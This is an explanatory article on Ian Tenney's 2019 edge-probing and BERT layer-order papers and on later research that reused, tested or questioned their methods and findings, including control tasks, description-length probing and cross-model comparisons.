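# The influence of Ian Tenney's probing research on BERTology and layer-wise analysis

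## The two 2019 papers: edge probing and the order of BERT's layers

BERTology is research on how BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and similar models work and what they represent internally. Ian Tenney of Google was the first author of two 2019 papers that shaped much of it. In *What do you learn from context?* (the "edge-probing paper"), Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced edge probing, a common format for testing how much linguistic structure a small classifier can recover from a model's internal vectors. In July 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick used that format in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (the "pipeline paper") to argue that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, with parts of speech near the bottom and coreference higher up.

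Researchers still use edge probing and debate the order of the layers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) builds on edge probing to study analogical reasoning. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, concluded that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". However, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline from syntax to semantics as the emerging consensus about large language models, and partly confirms that pipeline.

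### BERT, its layers and probes

BERT takes a piece of text and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token (a word or a fragment of a word). Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built it as a Transformer encoder, which is a stack of layers of the same design. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens on both sides. BERT-base has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per vector and 340 million parameters. The embeddings sit below the first layer, and researchers count them as layer 0. They come from a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces and contain no information about the neighbouring words. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer, so each token in BERT-large has 25 representations, including the one at layer 0.

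Devlin and colleagues trained BERT without grammatical labels. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to predict the originals from the surrounding words. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text, which consisted of 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Most users then fine-tune BERT, adjusting all its parameters for a particular task such as answering questions.

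A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a linguistic label, such as "noun" or "verb", from a model's representations while keeping the model's parameters fixed. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the representations must contain something that correlates with the label and is fairly easy to extract.

The labels in this work come from an older way of building language software. Before pretrained networks became standard, engineers often chained separate programs together, with each relying on the output of the ones before it. The first tagged each word's part of speech, the next parsed the sentence into phrases and grammatical relations, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. The pipeline paper's title refers to this chain as the "classical NLP pipeline" (NLP stands for natural language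 processing).

Hints of a similar ordering inside neural networks predate both papers. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) examined language models of three architectures and found that the embedding layer captured little beyond the form of words, such as their endings. Part-of-speech tagging worked best from low layers (the first of four in the recurrent network, the second of six in the Transformer and the third of 16 in the convolutional network). Predicting phrase structure worked best from the same layer or a higher one, and pronoun reference from layers near the top, while the last layers specialised in predicting words. This was already a hierarchy, but it rested on a handful of tasks, and the pronoun test used a different procedure from the tests for tags and phrases.

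### How edge probing works

The edge-probing paper put many tasks into one format. Much linguistic annotation amounts to a graph over a sentence, with labelled edges attached to spans of words. Tenney and colleagues broke each task down into single edges that a classifier can label one at a time.

1. The researchers feed the sentence to a pretrained encoder with frozen weights, which returns one vector per token.
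2. The human annotation supplies one or two spans, such as a verb and its object. The probe does not have to find them.
3. The probe projects the vectors down to 256 dimensions, with a separate projection for each of the two spans, and then pools the vectors inside each span into one. The pooling is a weighted average whose weights the probe learns. Vectors outside the spans never enter the calculation.
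4. A two-layer neural network takes the pooled vector or vectors and outputs a separate probability for every possible label.
5. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the probe predicts).

In the edge-probing paper, the example for semantic role labelling, the task of saying what part each phrase plays in an event, is "I eat strawberry ice cream". The first span is "eat" and the second is "strawberry ice cream". The correct label is A1, the thing that undergoes the action, so the target is 1 for A1 and 0 for every other role, including A0 (the one who acts). The word "I" lies outside both spans, so the probe can learn about it only from information the encoder stored in the vectors for the other four words.

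That restriction is the most important part of the design. In "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary", the spans "pushed" and "John" contain the same words, but John is pushed in the first sentence and does the pushing in the second. A probe given only those words cannot tell the two cases apart, but a probe on BERT's upper layers can if the encoder has added information about John's position or role to the vector for "John".

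Supplying the spans makes every task easier than it would be in a working system, which must find phrases before labelling them. Tenney and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to isolate particular phenomena and score them all on one scale. They warned that their scores are not comparable with those of full parsers or coreference systems.

The suite covers eight types of task and produces ten scores, because coreference and semantic proto-roles have two datasets each. The table compares a probe trained on a mixture of all of BERT-large's layers with a lexical baseline, the same probe trained on the model's context-free embeddings.

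| Task | What the probe labels | Lexical baseline (F1) | BERT-large (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a word as noun, verb and so on | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | a phrase as noun phrase, verb phrase and so on | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | the grammatical relation of a word to its head, such as subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | a name as person, organisation, place and so on | 91.8 | 96.5 |
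| Semantic roles | the part a phrase plays in the event a verb describes | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | the same, for pronouns that grammar leaves ambiguous | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles (SPR1) | properties of a participant, such as awareness | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Semantic proto-roles (SPR2) | the same, on a second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 |
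| Relation classification | a real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Average | | 75.2 | 87.3 |

### What the baselines show

The lexical baseline is high. A probe given only the words in its spans averages 75.2 and reaches 91.8 on named entities, since "Disney" is usually a company regardless of context. Context therefore accounts for fewer than five points of BERT's 96.5 on named entities, a score that on its own would have looked like strong evidence about BERT's use of context. Most of the table's useful information is in the differences between its two columns.

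Tenney and colleagues interpreted the differences as a contrast between syntax and meaning. Context helped most on syntactic tasks such as constituent labeling (up 18.0 points for BERT-large) and less on tasks that call for semantic judgement, such as proto-roles (up 6.2 on SPR1 and 2.5 on SPR2). The same contrast appeared among semantic roles. With ELMo, an earlier model made of two recurrent layers, context added 19.0 points on the core roles, which follow grammar closely, and 8.8 on the others, such as purpose and cause.

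The contrast is less clear for BERT-large. Coreference on OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, gained 15.7 points, slightly more than dependencies did. Context removed about 77% of the lexical baseline's error for dependencies, 65% for OntoNotes coreference and 58% for constituents, compared with 30% for SPR1, so the lag is mainly in proto-roles. Relation classification is also meant to test semantics and shows the largest gain of all, but Tenney and colleagues found that many of its examples can be classified from a single word, such as "caused" for a cause-and-effect relation. When they gave the lexical baseline the words in the sentence without their order, it recovered more than 70% of the benefit of full ELMo. The Winograd gain is weak evidence because the dataset is small and the margin of error for BERT-large is about six points.

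Two further controls used ELMo only. One tested how much of the benefit comes from training and how much from the network's architecture. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's context-free word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices (matrices that preserve lengths and angles). This random network still beat the lexical baseline, because random mixing carries some information from one word to another. The trained weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement over that baseline.

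The other control tested how far away the useful context lies. The researchers gave the lexical probe a narrow convolution, which combines each word's vector with those of its immediate neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, the probe closed 72% of the average gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo. With two on each side, it closed 79% and matched ELMo on constituents. Most of what ELMo adds on these tasks is therefore information that a classifier could have gathered from a five-word window. ELMo kept a clearer lead on coreference, proto-roles and the non-core roles. Its score for labelling dependencies also fell by only seven points as the gap between a word and its head widened from zero to eight tokens, while the scores of the convolutional and random versions dropped quickly.

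The convolution was trained on the labelled examples while ELMo's layers stayed frozen, so the comparison somewhat favours the convolution. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with the word "structure", because a good constituent score can come from knowing that the word before the span is "the". The edge-probing paper doesn't include the same controls for BERT, since BERT came out after the original submission and its results were added in a revision.

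### Two ways to place a task in the layers

Tenney and colleagues presented deep models to the probe in two ways. They either joined the top layer's vectors to the embeddings or let the probe learn a weighted mixture of all layers. On constituents, BERT-large scored 80.1 the first way and 87.0 the second, so the most useful information was evidently somewhere in the middle layers. The pipeline paper used the same probe and the same kinds of task to find where.

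Its first measure reads the mixture itself. For a task τ, the probe receives for each token *i* the vector

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's representation at layer ℓ, L is the number of layers, γ is a single scaling factor, and the mixing weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are positive numbers that sum to 1. The probe learns γ and the weights along with everything else. Tenney, Das and Pavlick then computed the centre of gravity of the weights, the average layer number with each layer counted according to its weight:

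$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

For instance, with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 on layers 0 to 4, the centre of gravity is 2.5. Equal weights on all 25 representations of BERT-large give exactly 12, so a value near the middle may mean that the information is concentrated in the middle layers or that it is spread across all of them. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far the weights depart from a uniform spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when all layers have equal weight and rises as the weight concentrates on a few.

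The second measure looks at scores. The researchers trained a series of probes for each task: $P^{(0)}$ uses the embeddings alone, $P^{(1)}$ mixes layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The differential score of a layer is the change in F1 when the probe gains access to it, and the expected layer is the average layer number with each layer counted according to its differential score:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

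Suppose a four-layer model yields scores of 80, 88, 90, 94 and 93 at layers 0 to 4. The differences are 8, 2, 4 and −1, and the expected layer is

$$\frac{1\cdot 8 + 2\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 4 + 4\cdot(-1)}{8+2+4-1} = \frac{20}{13} \approx 1.5$$

The best score in this example comes at layer 3, but the expected layer is about half that, because the first layer alone supplied 8 of the 13 points. The small loss at layer 4 also lowers the figure. If the score had stayed at 94, the result would have been 24/14, or about 1.7. The 80 points already available at layer 0 do not enter the calculation. For named entities, words alone get the probe above 90, so the expected layer describes only where the small remaining gain occurs.

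### The order, and how firmly it holds

In BERT-large, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found part-of-speech tags earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, and they reported that this trend was consistent across both measures. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reaffirmed the experimental findings but disputed that they amount to a pipeline.

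Named entities have an uncertain place in the sequence. The published abstract puts them between parsing and semantic roles, but an earlier version of the abstract and the list in the results section both omit them. This may be because a single position describes the task poorly. In the measurements, many entity labels were recoverable at the first layer, and the rest became recoverable over the layers above, in decreasing numbers.

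Syntactic information tended to concentrate in a few layers, but for most semantic tasks no small group of layers held the information. For relation classification and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and scores kept rising slowly through nearly the whole network. Tenney and his co-authors left open whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether meaning is harder to localise. Either way, the popular summary that semantics is found in the top layers goes beyond the evidence.

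The two measures also disagree about absolute position. Differential scores for many tasks were highest in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, while the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many examples correctly and only the hard ones need more processing. This explanation is plausible and fits the difference between the measures. Differential scores measure where additional examples become solvable, while mixing weights measure which layers a probe draws on when it has all of them. A statement like "BERT handles dependencies at layer 6" therefore has no meaning unless the writer names the measure. The paper supports only a ranking of tasks based on averages.

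Individual sentences can depart from this order. Tenney and his co-authors took sentences from OntoNotes and recorded what the probes predicted as they added layers. One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat" and "toronto" is a baseball team. According to the pipeline paper's poster, the probes had settled on "toronto" as the thing acted upon by layers 2 to 3, and the entity label shifted from a place to an organisation over layers 3 to 7. A strict pipeline would have fixed the entity type before the semantic role. In a second sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the predicted entity type changed from a date to an organisation at layers 4 to 5, and the role of agent emerged at layers 6 to 9.

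These traces suggest but don't establish that BERT itself revises its decisions. Each step comes from a separately trained probe, so a changed label shows only that the added layer shifted the evidence available to a classifier enough to change the label. It is also unclear how often this happens. In the earlier abstract the encoder "occasionally inverts the order", while in the published one the model "can and often does" adjust the pipeline. That is a considerable change of emphasis, and the two traced sentences offer little evidence for either wording.

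In their section on limitations, Tenney, Das and Pavlick called the work exploratory and noted that it concerned a single encoder, so others would have to test whether the trends held elsewhere. They added that a probe may miss a pattern that is present, and that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it, or whether it does. They recommended combining probing with studies of how models behave.

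## How other researchers reused the edge-probing suite

The edge-probing tasks came with working software, which made them easy to reuse. The open-source toolkit *jiant* (Pruksachatkun, Yeres and colleagues, 2020) began at a 2018 summer workshop supported by Johns Hopkins University. Tenney co-authored the paper describing it, and both of his 2019 papers had used early versions. The toolkit offered more than 50 language tasks, including the edge-probing suite, and could load BERT, GPT-2 and most other well-known encoders of the time. Training an edge probe on a frozen BERT took three lines of configuration: the name of the model, the name of the task and an instruction to keep the model's weights fixed. Researchers could therefore keep the tasks and the probe constant while changing something about the model.

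### What fine-tuning changes

Tenney and Pavlick were among the first to reuse the suite. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), they worked with Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues to test whether BERT loses linguistic information when it is fine-tuned for a task. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing. They then froze each model and trained edge probes on a mixture of all its layers. The table gives the original F1 scores and how much they changed after fine-tuning.

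| Task | BERT-base | Embeddings only | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | −15.6 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Named entities | 96.2 | −6.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −13.6 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −5.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
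| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 84.6 | −6.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relations | 79.5 | −20.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Fine-tuning lowers scores by at most 2.9 points, while removing context lowers them by at least 5.8. Many of the changes from fine-tuning are no larger than the 0.7-point difference between repeated runs. Merchant and colleagues concluded that the linguistic information survives fine-tuning, although fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts and may not use it.

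A probe that reads all the layers can't show where a model has changed, so Merchant and colleagues also compared the layers directly. They computed the similarity between every pair of vectors for 5,000 tokens, then correlated the fine-tuned model's similarities with the original's. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to about layer 7, while the parsing model diverged from layer 4 or 5. For MNLI, even the second-to-last layer kept a correlation of 0.84. Consistent with this, accuracy on MNLI held up in freezing experiments unless the researchers froze the last two layers.

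### How much text a model needs

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) ran all ten edge-probing tasks on 16 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that differed in how much text they were trained on. Twelve were trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, with three models at each size. One was the public RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words, and three had random weights. They rescaled each task's scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1, then fitted a curve to the results.

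On that curve, fewer than 20 million words produce 90% of the attainable improvement across the suite. Syntactic tasks reach that level with about 10 million, while semantic tasks are still improving slightly after 100 million. The exception is Winograd coreference, which requires common sense. Its scores are noisy and rise clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Most of the learning curves for these tasks were steepest beyond 1 billion words and showed little sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Two models can therefore have almost the same edge-probing score and differ greatly in what they can do. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the larger models gain common-sense knowledge, or that models encode linguistic features long before they can use them, but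 the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also cited a conflicting result for T5, a Google model, which had done about as well on such tasks with 500 million words as with 34 billion when trained for the same number of steps. Repeating text may therefore partly substitute for new text.

### Letting a probe find categories

Both studies scored models against categories that linguists had fixed in advance. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, withheld the categories. They turned four of the suite's tasks into yes-or-no questions, so that a probe learned whether a phrase was a named entity, for example, but never whether it was a person or a date. Inside the probe were 32 unnamed classes. The probe gives a phrase one score per class, $z_1$ to $z_{32}$, and combines them:

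$$P(\text{entity}) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{z_i}}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{z_i}}$$

The probe outputs "yes" if any one class scores high, so it can use different classes for different kinds of entity. Two extra terms in the training objective favor using many classes overall but only one for each phrase. The researchers then compared the classes with the human labels, using an F1 score that is high when members of a human category are grouped together and apart from everything else.

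ELMo had a clear category of persons (0.81, against 0.48 for BERT-large), while BERT had one of dates (0.70, against 0.38 for ELMo). Both models grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with ordinals such as "first" and separated them from larger numbers, a distinction that isn't in the annotation. These findings are stronger than a high score from an ordinary probe because the probe was trained without labels for these categories.

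Overall agreement was modest. On named entities both models scored 0.50, compared with 0.26 for BERT's embeddings and 0.87 for a BERT probe trained on the actual labels. On semantic roles they scored 0.24, slightly below the embeddings, partly because they divided the roles more finely than the annotators had. BERT's classes were equivalent to about 19 equally common ones, compared with about nine in the annotation. A finer division is reasonable for labels like A1, whose exact meaning depends on the verb. A missing category, however, is weak evidence of what the model represents. Michael and colleagues noted that BERT splits rare words such as names into fragments, which may have kept this method from detecting a person category.

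### How much a probe can memorise

All this work depends on a trained classifier, and a flexible classifier may learn a task largely by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to check for this. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always be labelled a determiner. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

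Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer, using the Penn Treebank, a standard parsed corpus. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. When the task was to find the word each word depends on, the same kind of probe scored higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity for parts of speech to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

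Hewitt and Liang didn't test the edge-probing suite, but they listed the edge-probing paper among those that used nonlinear probes. Its probe has a hidden layer of 256 units, and they considered even a few hundred too many. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about edge probing, though they don't measure how much its probes memorise. Michael and colleagues followed Hewitt and Liang's advice and used the smallest hidden layer that kept at least 97% of the best score.

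Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and that the probe uses this information. A small difference in accuracy between layers is weak evidence about where a model represents grammar.

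Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is an artificial exercise in memorising, because it gives a word like "love" only one label, while in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representations themselves may contain what the control task requires. This seems right, since a representation that preserves word identity makes the random labels easier to learn, whatever the probe.

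Researchers still use the method. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the check on probe capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to chains of reasoning by attaching random labels to positions in the chain, because a probe could succeed there by learning which position a state came from.

### Measuring the effort of extraction

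Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also counts effort. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. At 0.99, it takes about 0.015 bits. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

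One of their two methods, the online code, does this indirectly. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each when there are K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next portion. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} C_j, \qquad C_j = \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y \mid x)}$$

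Here S is the number of portions, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first portion, and $C_j$ is the number of bits needed to encode portion $D_j$. The term $q_{j-1}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier portions assigns to the correct label y given the representation x. The code is short if the probe can learn the task from a few examples, and long if it must memorise thousands of arbitrary pairs, because earlier pairs don't help it predict the label of a new word. The other method, the variational code, explicitly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

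Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on ELMo's embeddings. One was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but its description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Eight of the ten designs were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten had a shorter description length for the real ones.

They then took seven tasks from the edge-probing suite and compared trained ELMo with the random-weight version that Tenney and colleagues had used as a control. These are the results for the first layer above the embeddings, with the online code:

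| Task | Accuracy, trained (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random | Kilobits, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |
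| Relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

Encoding the labels takes between 27% and 90% more bits with the random network than with the trained one, so pretraining makes every one of these labels easier to extract. The contrast with accuracy is partly due to scale. For parts of speech, accuracy differs by only two points while the code is 53% longer, but the error rate also nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. The control tasks are stronger evidence for using description length, because accuracy gave the wrong order there.

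Using description length as the measure has rarely overturned a conclusion on the edge-probing suite. Zhang and colleagues computed description lengths for their models and found nearly the same learning curve as with ordinary probes. Merchant and colleagues found little difference after fine-tuning on most tasks, except that training on parsing made dependency labels easier to learn.

### Patterns in the suite's own data

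A better measure doesn't help if the test examples are too easy, a problem Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) identified in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* They fine-tuned BERT-base on four question-answering datasets and ran four of the suite's tasks on its top layer. Scores barely changed, as in the earlier study of fine-tuning. They then trained BERT on SQuAD questions with random noun phrases as answers. Its question-answering F1 was 7.4, compared with 81.9 after normal training, yet its coreference probe still scored 78.9, compared with 81.2 before any fine-tuning.

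They next used Quoref, a dataset whose questions are meant to require coreference. After removing questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, they compared a fully fine-tuned model with one whose encoder was frozen. On the remaining questions, the fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 38.4 and the frozen model 6.8. On the coreference probe, the two models scored 83.1 and 81.7, a difference within the margin of error.

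To find out why, Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote a program that uses no representations. If a test item also occurs in the training data, the program returns its training label. Otherwise, it guesses according to how common each label is. It scored 88.7 on parts of speech (BERT-base scored 96.1), 73.3 on named entities (93.1), 44.5 on semantic roles (81.1) and 78.1 on coreference (81.2). Always answering "no" on coreference gives 78.3% accuracy, because most of the pairs don't corefer. They argued that a control task can't reveal this, since with two labels it would merely swap "yes" and "no".

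The lexical baseline in the edge-probing paper partly controls for memorisation. It scored 88.1 on parts of speech, close to the lookup program's score, so the gain over that baseline excludes most of what memorising can achieve. Studies that compare only full scores lack this control.

To correct for this, Ray Choudhury and colleagues separated easy test items from hard ones, and for coreference they treated the rarer "yes" pairs as hard. The best fine-tuned encoder, trained on Quoref, beat the original BERT by only 1.9 points overall but by 13.3 on the hard pairs. The worst scored 2.3 points below the original BERT overall and 14.7 below it on the hard pairs. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning does improve the encoding of coreference and that the imbalance in the dataset had hidden the improvement.

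The 13.3-point gain is weaker evidence of a real improvement than it appears. The same encoder lost 1.2 points on the "no" pairs, which are more than three times as numerous, so some of the gain may come from the probe answering "yes" more readily. Coreference was also the only one of the four tasks to show a substantial gain under the split. The evidence of damage is broader. On parts of speech, the worst encoder lost 4.1 points overall and 12.3 on the hard items, and on named entities it lost 6.9 and 12.5.

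## The layer order in "A Primer in BERTology" and in later tests

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), the first survey of research on BERT, covered more than 150 studies and drew on Tenney's two papers. It cited the edge-probing paper as evidence that BERT encodes both syntax (parts of speech, phrases) and meaning (entity types, relations, semantic roles, proto-roles). It reported the pipeline paper's layer order alongside conflicting results, and repeated the paper's warning that a successful probe doesn't show how a model uses what the probe found. On five of the eight tasks, giving the probe certain extra layers, usually near the top, lowered its score. The survey listed this result, which gets little attention elsewhere, among the signs that parts of BERT are redundant.

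Probes score very well on named entities, but Rogers and colleagues were sceptical. In a study by Balasubramanian and colleagues, replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85% of the predictions, which Rogers and colleagues took to suggest that BERT has no general idea of a named entity. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A vector for "Toronto" can encode both that the word names a place and a great deal about Toronto in particular. A coreference system that relies on the particulars will change its answer when another city replaces Toronto, even though a probe labels both cities correctly. The 85% figure is better evidence that a high probe score is a poor guide to what drives a model's predictions. The high lexical baseline on named entities was already a reason for caution.

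### The conflict over the layers

Rogers and colleagues found wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. Hewitt and Manning reconstructed the depth of words in a syntax tree most successfully from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large. Goldberg found that BERT handled subject-verb agreement best around layers 8 and 9.

The disagreement concerned the simplest syntactic tasks, tagging parts of speech and chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases without building a full tree). The pipeline paper places basic syntax in the early layers. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah partly agreed in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, finding the lower layers more useful for chunking and the middle layers more useful for parsing. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues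 found that both tagging and chunking worked best from the middle layers of BERT-base and BERT-large. Rogers and her co-authors pointed out that the three papers, all from 2019, each used a different set of tasks, but did not resolve the conflict.

Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues looked for the layer with the best score, which can be far above the expected layer for the same task if the first layers supply most of the gain. The pipeline paper's mixing weights, which pointed to higher layers than its differential scores did, fit Liu's result much better.

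Jawahar and colleagues also concluded, more broadly, that BERT captures surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. This became a popular summary of BERT. They had tested BERT-base on the ten tasks of SentEval, a benchmark whose probes classify whole sentences. Niu and colleagues later used those results to list the best layer for each task.

| Task | What the probe must determine | Level | Best layer |
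|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | how long the sentence is | surface | 3 |
| Word content | which word from a fixed list it contains | surface | 4 |
| Tree depth | how deep its syntax tree is | syntactic | 6 |
| Top constituents | the sequence of its main phrases | syntactic | 7 |
| Bigram shift | whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | syntactic | 9 |
| Subject number | whether the subject is singular or plural | semantic | 6 |
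| Object number | whether the object is singular or plural | semantic | 7 |
| Tense | the tense of the main verb | semantic | 9 |
| Coordination inversion | whether two joined clauses have swapped places | semantic | 9 |
| Odd man out | whether a different word has replaced a noun or verb | semantic | 12 |

The surface tasks clearly peak first, but the semantic tasks, apart from odd man out, peak at the same layers as the syntactic ones. Rogers and colleagues called the conclusion surprising for this reason, and added that performance on three of the semantic tasks dropped considerably between the middle of the network and the last layer.

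Niu and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of tasks and runs from 1 (every pair in the predicted order) to −1 (every pair reversed). It was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks. Of the 15 pairings of a syntactic task with a semantic one, eight have the semantic task in a higher layer, three have it in a lower layer and four are ties. Some differences between layers are also tiny, such as the 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11 for tense. One of Niu's reviewers objected that tense and number concern grammar rather than meaning, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Jawahar's results therefore give little support to a separate semantic stage above the syntactic one.

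### Other models and the length of vectors

Tenney, Das and Pavlick had studied only BERT. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021), Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues ran five of the edge-probing tasks on the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet learns by predicting the words of a sentence in shuffled order, and ELECTRA by detecting which words another network has replaced.

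They began with a weakness in the mixing weights. A layer's contribution to the mixture depends on the length of its vectors as well as its weight. For example, a layer with vectors of length 30 and a weight of 0.2 contributes a vector of length 6, while a layer with vectors of length 10 and a weight of 0.4 contributes one of length 4. Ranking these two layers by weight alone would put them in the wrong order.

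Fayyaz and colleagues measured vector lengths on samples of 500 tokens. XLNet's embeddings were far shorter than the vectors in its other layers, so a probe has to give them a large weight for them to contribute much to the mix. Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier taken such a weight as a sign that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference, but that conclusion now looks unreliable. BERT's vectors are about the same length in every layer, so the problem affects the pipeline paper less. But Fayyaz and colleagues warned that even small differences might matter, and they didn't measure BERT-large, the pipeline paper's main model. Scaling all vectors to the same length before mixing them removes the problem.

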